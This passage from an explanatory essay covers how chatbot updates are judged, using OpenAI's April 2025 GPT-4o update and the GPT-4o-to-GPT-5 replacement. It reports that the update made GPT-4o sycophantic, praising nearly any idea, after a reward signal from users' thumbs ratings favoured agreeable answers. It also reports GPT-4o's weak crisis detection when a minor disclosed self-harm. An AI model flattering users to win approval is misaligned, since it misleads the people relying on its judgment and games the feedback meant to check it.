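| New users | 80% of use | 20% of use | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +2 |
| Existing users | 30% of use | 70% of use | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3 |

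Habit does not cause the five-point difference, though it could be mistaken for resistance to change, so waiting for existing users to adjust would not reduce it. The developer could discover this by comparing new and existing users within each type of task, if it had recorded the task. The two groups may also differ in age, profession, language or willingness to pay, and in ways that nobody records.

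Tracking the gap over time helps show whether habit or the mix of tasks caused it. In the earlier example, the loss among existing users shrank from 6 points to 1, which suggests they adjusted, since a loss caused by the mix of tasks should persist. This test is imperfect because new users may bring longer documents as they gain experience, and some existing users may leave. Randomly assigning the length of exposure, as Google does, separates habit from other differences between people more reliably.

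Novelty also affects newcomers' judgments. Both versions are new to them, so the excitement of trying a chatbot should affect both equally, but some styles may lose their appeal faster than others, as warmth did in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

How users are grouped can create a false result. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test of a ranking method for the search engine Bing in which sessions per user rose both among people who had seen a certain type of extra link and among people who hadn't, but did not detectably change overall. The new ranking showed those links to fewer people, so some moderately active users moved from the first group to the second, which raised both averages.

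Suppose two people who see the link use the product on 10 and 8 days a month, an average of 9. Two others who don't see it use the product on 4 and 2 days, an average of 3. If the person with 8 days stops seeing the link but behaves as before, the averages become 10 and about 4.7. Both averages rise, although nobody uses the product more. A chatbot developer should therefore classify people by their history before the experiment, since a new version can affect who becomes a "regular user" during it.

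Splitting the results into many groups can also produce false positives. A developer that examines 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent effect by chance. New users are often one of the smaller groups, so their results are also noisier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows what can go wrong when a developer puts favourable live results ahead of experts' doubts. OpenAI says it first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that score highly on a set of reward signals. For this update it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

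Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, and memory sometimes made the problem worse.

OpenAI then reviewed the update in several ways, including automated offline tests and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

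*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful to try on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, but accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had created a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

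OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

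The previous version was also sycophantic. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored March version among them. If the control group in the A/B test had that version, as seems likely, the test could show only which of two sycophantic models people preferred. Asking an absolute question, such as whether the praise was deserved, might have revealed more.

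### Which judges missed the problem

Most of the trial users probably already used ChatGPT, and their attachment to the old version didn't stop them from liking HH. OpenAI does not say how long the trial lasted. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The choice of measures contributed too. Thumbs ratings had helped to train the update, and they were also among the results OpenAI normally examines in an A/B test. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a measure of approval, so the ratings were not an independent check. Return visits were no better as a safeguard, because flattery can bring people back.

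Judging by the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, a fresh panel would probably have made the same mistake. People in those experiments still liked being agreed with over three weeks, so a longer A/B test with the same questions might also have picked HH. Longer exposure helps when people can discover the fault and the developer asks about it.

The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem, but they had long experience with models and were not really fresh raters. They also knew OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so they had a standard that didn't depend on whether an answer pleased them.

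The wider public exposed the fault within days, so how long each person used the model can't be the whole explanation. The number of users and their public discussion probably mattered more. Someone whose business plan receives lavish praise may think the plan deserves it, but seeing the same praise for a stranger's cereal café makes it obvious that the praise is indiscriminate. A developer could recreate this comparison before launch by showing each rater a model's responses to ten people's ideas, some good and some terrible.

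Public complaints are poor evidence of what most users thought. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users. Other users liked an agreeable model, and Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among GPT-4o's fans when OpenAI set the model's retirement for 13 February 2026.

The case supports expert review and broad, sustained exposure more than it supports fresh panels, but one failure isn't enough to determine how much weight experts deserve, because that also depends on how often they object to good updates. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates are bad, and that experts object to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of their 26 objections, or 31%, are correct. Blocking every update they objected to would stop 18 good ones, while ignoring their objections would let through 8 bad ones. A developer could instead use each objection to design a specific test. If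 experts say that a model "feels off", for example, testers might ask it about bad business ideas and count how often it approves.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those involving personality, reliability and deception, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its A/B experiments. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, after releasing the April update with little explanation.

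Another proposal was an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some versions before release and comment on them. Written comments could reveal faults that a thumbs-up rate would not show. But volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and they would know that the version is new, so selection and label effects could bias their feedback.

OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it uses feedback. How much this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people a month later whether the advice proved useful will tell it something that an immediate rating can't. But if it counts return visits, it may again reward a model for telling people what they want to hear.

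Commercial pressure favours the simpler measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

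## GPT-4o against GPT-5, judged by blinded panels and attached users

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a little over three months after withdrawing the flattering April update to GPT-4o. Within hours, many users were asking for the old model back. Few other version changes have left a record from both kinds of judge. Over the next year, blinded raters compared the two models in several settings, and thousands of attached users explained publicly why they wanted to keep GPT-4o.

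### Replacement, return and retirement

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it without notice. According to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), eight older models disappeared at once and existing GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that people would no longer have to pick a model for each task. Fortune (2025) explains that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models, with a router that sent harder requests to the ones that reason at length.

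The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again, but free users could not. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman admitting that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work.

People who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In a September 2025 statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley said that ChatGPT might switch mid-conversation to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when the subject became sensitive or emotional.

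OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It removed the original GPT-5 for most users on the same day as GPT-4o, because GPT-5.2 had replaced it.

### A blinded panel on personal topics

The data company Surge AI tested the users' complaint by paying 490 vetted evaluators for 850 conversations. The conversations covered topics where personality matters, such as venting, casual chat and sensitive life advice, and excluded mathematics and science. An evaluator wrote a prompt, and gpt-5-chat-latest and chatgpt-4o-latest, which Willison describes as how developers access the model used in ChatGPT, both replied. The models were labelled A and B, and Surge AI shuffled the labels for each conversation. Evaluators rated each model on 13 criteria, including length, emotional intelligence and sycophancy, explained their ratings in writing,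 and chose a winner. They spent 750 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% ending in a tie.

The evaluators noticed much the same difference as the protesters. They found GPT-4o's phrasing more human and thought GPT-5's politeness sometimes seemed detached, although they marked more than half of both models' responses as robotic. They did not always prefer the warmer reply. When one evaluator complained about having no success at dating, GPT-4o offered reassurance, while GPT-5 also suggested asking trusted friends for feedback, and the evaluator chose GPT-5. Another felt that GPT-5 gave useful advice but missed the vulnerability in the message, which GPT-4o had recognized. Evaluators reported at least minor sycophancy 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.

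### How far 48 to 43 is from a tie

Surge AI describes this result as a slight preference for GPT-4o in one passage and a "clear preference" in its conclusion. The second description is too strong. Without the ties there were about 774 decisive verdicts, of which GPT-4o won

48 / (48 + 43) ≈ 52.7%

If evaluators had no preference overall, this share would vary around 50% with a standard error of √(0.25 / 774), or 1.8 percentage points. The observed share is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time (p ≈ 0.13). Because Surge AI rounded its percentages, the exact p could be between 0.07 and 0.22, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

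The calculation also treats the 850 verdicts as independent, although 490 people gave them, an average of 1.7 each. If two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance rises by about 22% and p rises to about 0.17.

The margin of error is more informative than the p-value. GPT-4o's true share of decisive verdicts was probably between 49% and 56%, so GPT-5 could have been level or very slightly ahead, but a large lead for either version on these topics is unlikely. The panel's estimate of V + S for GPT-5 in the earlier equation is ln(43/48), or −0.11, which puts GPT-5 about 19 Elo points behind GPT-4o.

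Surge AI sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits when human judges appear to notice something that automated tests miss. It paid for the study itself and worked with no developer on it. Its commercial interest may help explain why the conclusion is worded more strongly than the modest published percentages support.

The panel was probably not strictly fresh either. Surge AI does not report which assistants its evaluators had used, and ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Evaluators who knew GPT-4o well could have recognised it by its emojis, which the study left in.

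### A public blind test and its short answers

An anonymous developer built a website where anyone could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 blind. VentureBeat reports that visitors chose between two answers to the same prompt in 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learnt which model they had favoured. The developer used GPT-5 without extended reasoning and told both models to keep answers short and unformatted, so that visitors couldn't tell them apart too easily. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

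These posts are weak evidence. People chose to take the test, and only some of them shared their results. Someone who had defended GPT-4o all week and then picked GPT-5 might have posted the result because it was funny or hidden it because it was embarrassing. Each result is also noisy. Someone with no preference has about a 34% chance of picking the same model at least seven times in ten rounds, and anyone who completes five rounds will appear to favour one model because a tie is impossible.

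The short answers improved the blinding, but the instructions suppressed the expansive, emoji-filled manner that GPT-4o's fans liked, which was much of what people were arguing about. Surge AI left that manner in and found GPT-4o slightly ahead, which suggests that some people voted for it because of its style. But the two tests also used different people and prompts, and neither lead is reliable.

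### Blinded verdicts beyond personal topics

GPT-4o also appealed to Arena voters, strangers who ask questions of every kind without knowing which model they are judging. In October 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed its latest version at 1,440 points, level with the reasoning version of GPT-5 at 1,437, while GPT-5 Chat was in tenth place. Thirteen months later Arena (2026) ranked the three models in the same order, at 101st, 113th and 126th of 427. These rankings do not settle which version was better, because Arena voters have known style biases and GPT-5 Chat had tied for first place among Scale AI's users.

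The result was different for creative writing, which many protesters named as GPT-4o's strength. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an experiment had seven students of English and psychology read pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's 60% of the time when GPT-5 used its automatic reasoning setting and 63% when it used its high setting. They also favoured GPT-5 on empathy and on provoking emotion, the qualities that protesters said it lacked.

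The readers agreed with one another barely more than chance, and each story was a single attempt at one of 20 premises. A finished 500-word story is also a poor test of collaboration, because it doesn't show readers how the model responds to a rejected idea, which matters to a novelist who has spent months developing characters with GPT-4o.

### Empathy scores from an automated judge

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) argue that the protesters misdescribed what they had lost. They ran 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship five times with each model, and an AI judge scored the replies out of 10. Empathy averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

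This does not refute the complaint about coldness. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o for most conversations, and the researchers instructed every model to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in how warm they normally are. The researchers' own company made the judge. Automated judges can also differ sharply from people on such questions. In the story experiment, an AI judge scored GPT-5's story higher overall in all 40 pairs, while human readers preferred it only three times in five.

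The crisis finding deserves more attention because it concerns a quality most users would never see. In a conversation where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. If the full GPT-5 improved similarly, a developer would have a good reason to replace GPT-4o, even if fresh raters were evenly split and regular users strongly preferred the older model.

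### What the protesters wrote

Protesters posted on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, all from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 13% of posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work and similar tasks, and 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Each figure includes the 6% of posts that expressed both.

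People who depended on GPT-4o at work had learnt its quirks and built routines around it. One wrote that losing a creative partner without notice was a huge blow to their business. These users lost the fit between the model and their work. Attached users described GPT-4o as a friend who had died or a source of comfort in depression. One had named their assistant Rui and felt that Rui could not exist in any other model.

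Lai also examined when protesters demanded rights, such as consent or a say in the decision. Of the posts that used strongly coercive words such as "forced", 51.6% included such demands, compared with about 15% of posts that complained about choice more mildly or not at all. Only 31 posts used the coercive words, so the true share could be from about 35% to 68%, and one prolific account could have written several of them. Posts expressed attachment about equally often whether or not they mentioned lost choice.

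Lai concludes that the removal of choice was a key catalyst for the protest. That is plausible, since people resist more when someone openly takes a freedom away. But the posts show only that the two kinds of language occur together. People who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to describe a product change as "forced".

Wu compiled a fuller list of reasons from a larger collection of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, gathered from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model classified the posts. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and a post could count towards two reasons.

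| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason | Could a short blinded test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% | No |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% | Yes |
| Users' rights and the fairness of the decision | 29.2% | No |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% | In part |
| Wider social values | 25.2% | No |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% | No |

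Surge AI's evaluators could directly assess only one of these reasons and partly assess another. Many protesters were judging a relationship or a company's decision, and might have written the same posts even if GPT-5's answers had been slightly better in every blinded comparison.

The categories overlap more than the table shows. Of the posts that mentioned personal support and shared history, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship, so a user's working habits and affection often developed together. The exact shares are provisional because Wu has not finished checking the automated classification.

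Neither collection can show how many users objected, because people mostly add #keep4o to a post when they want to keep GPT-4o, and a few of them posted a great deal. In Lai's data, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

### The 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. It did not give the total, but 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users reported in August 2025 would be 700,000 people. Wu's 6,270 accounts are less than 1% of that, so the people who protested publicly were probably a small minority even of those who still used GPT-4o.

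The figure understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because most users could not choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers had the menu of models. Subscribers who did have it also had to select GPT-4o instead of accepting the default. The share of users who choose the model on a given day is therefore a product of three shares:

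share choosing = share with access × share of those who prefer it × share of those who act on the preference that day

Suppose that 5% of users have access to GPT-4o, 10% of those users prefer it, and 20% of those who prefer it select it on a typical day. Then 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1%, of all users select it that day. These inputs are invented, but OpenAI's figure could therefore arise even if one subscriber in ten preferred the old model. If everyone who preferred it selected it every day, the same figure would mean that one subscriber in fifty preferred it.

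GPT-4o had earlier been the default, and Willison observes that the confusing menu led many people to stay with it. Its enormous use before August 2025 therefore doesn't prove that users were attached to it either.

Routing may also have reduced the later figure. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations were the most likely to get answers from another model, so they had less reason to keep selecting GPT-4o. Others may have left ChatGPT. By January the alternative was GPT-5.2, whose personality OpenAI says it had improved in response to feedback from GPT-4o's supporters. The 0.1% figure therefore helps explain why OpenAI no longer wanted to maintain GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence of whether GPT-5 was a good replacement in August.

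### Why a near-even vote can hide a grave loss

A vote counts how many people prefer each version, not how much they care. If 20 of 1,000 users would be deeply upset to lose GPT-4o and the other 980 have mild preferences that split evenly, GPT-4o wins the vote 510 to 490. A panel the size of Surge AI's could not distinguish that margin from a tie. Among 700 million users, the same 2% would be 14 million deeply upset people. Surge AI's result and the protest can therefore both accurately reflect the same version change.

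Attachment would make losing GPT-4o feel worse to regular users than to people who had not used it regularly. In month-long trials, people became sadder about losing a chatbot as the weeks passed, even though they enjoyed talking to a warm chatbot less. Some of the protest therefore probably came from attachment distorting users' judgment.

Panelists who meet each model for one conversation have no shared history or routines to lose. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, one user valued GPT-4o for remembering their shared history and expected that continuity to disappear with it. Old conversations stayed in ChatGPT and reopened in GPT-5, but users may have lost a familiar way of using ChatGPT.

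Self-selection must also have contributed, because people who didn't mind GPT-5 had no reason to join a campaign. Anger at the removal itself must have contributed too, judging by how often protesters wrote about rights. A developer can cause that anger by withdrawing the old model overnight, whether the new one is better or worse.

The complaint about warmth still had some basis. Surge AI's evaluators had no campaign to support and did not know which model was which, yet they too found GPT-4o more human and GPT-5 more distant. This suggests that the protesters were not reacting only to change, though some of GPT-4o's appeal may have been style bias. The evaluators disagreed about whether being more distant made GPT-5 worse. OpenAI later treated the complaint as useful feedback and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so that users with opposite tastes could have different defaults.

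### Data that would separate the explanations

Nobody has published a blinded comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 among people who had used GPT-4o for months, so we don't know how much that prior use would make their judgments differ from those of Surge AI's panel. The simplest first step would be for Surge AI to ask its 490 evaluators which assistants they had used, and how heavily, and then split the existing results by their answers. Each of the other explanations needs its own comparison.

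| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Long-term GPT-4o users and newcomers judge the same unlabelled replies | Long-term users favour GPT-4o much more but can't point to a fault |
| Lost memory and routines | Long-term users do their own work with each version, with and without their memories and saved prompts | GPT-4o's advantage appears mainly when both are present |
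| Selection of the loudest | A random sample of people who used GPT-4o in July 2025 | Most are indifferent or prefer GPT-5 |
| Anger at removal | Some users learn that both versions will stay, others that GPT-4o is going | The second group rates the same GPT-5 replies lower |
| A lasting difference in warmth | Newcomers use one version for a month, then try both | They still prefer GPT-4o's manner |

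OpenAI already has some of the relevant data. Altman promised to watch usage after restoring GPT-4o, but the company published only the final usage figure of 0.1%. Daily figures for subscribers who had used GPT-4o before August would be far more informative. If many went back to it in the first week and then moved to GPT-5 within a month, they were probably adjusting to the change. If they stayed until late September and left when emotional messages began going to other models, routing is the more likely cause. If some used GPT-4o steadily until February, that would be evidence of lasting fit or attachment, and the tests in the table could distinguish between the two.

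Outside researchers can no longer run those tests on the version that people wanted to keep. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from its API on 17 February 2026, four days after it retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT. When Wu wrote, the newest dated version still available from OpenAI was from November 2024, before the updates that shaped the GPT-4o of 2025.
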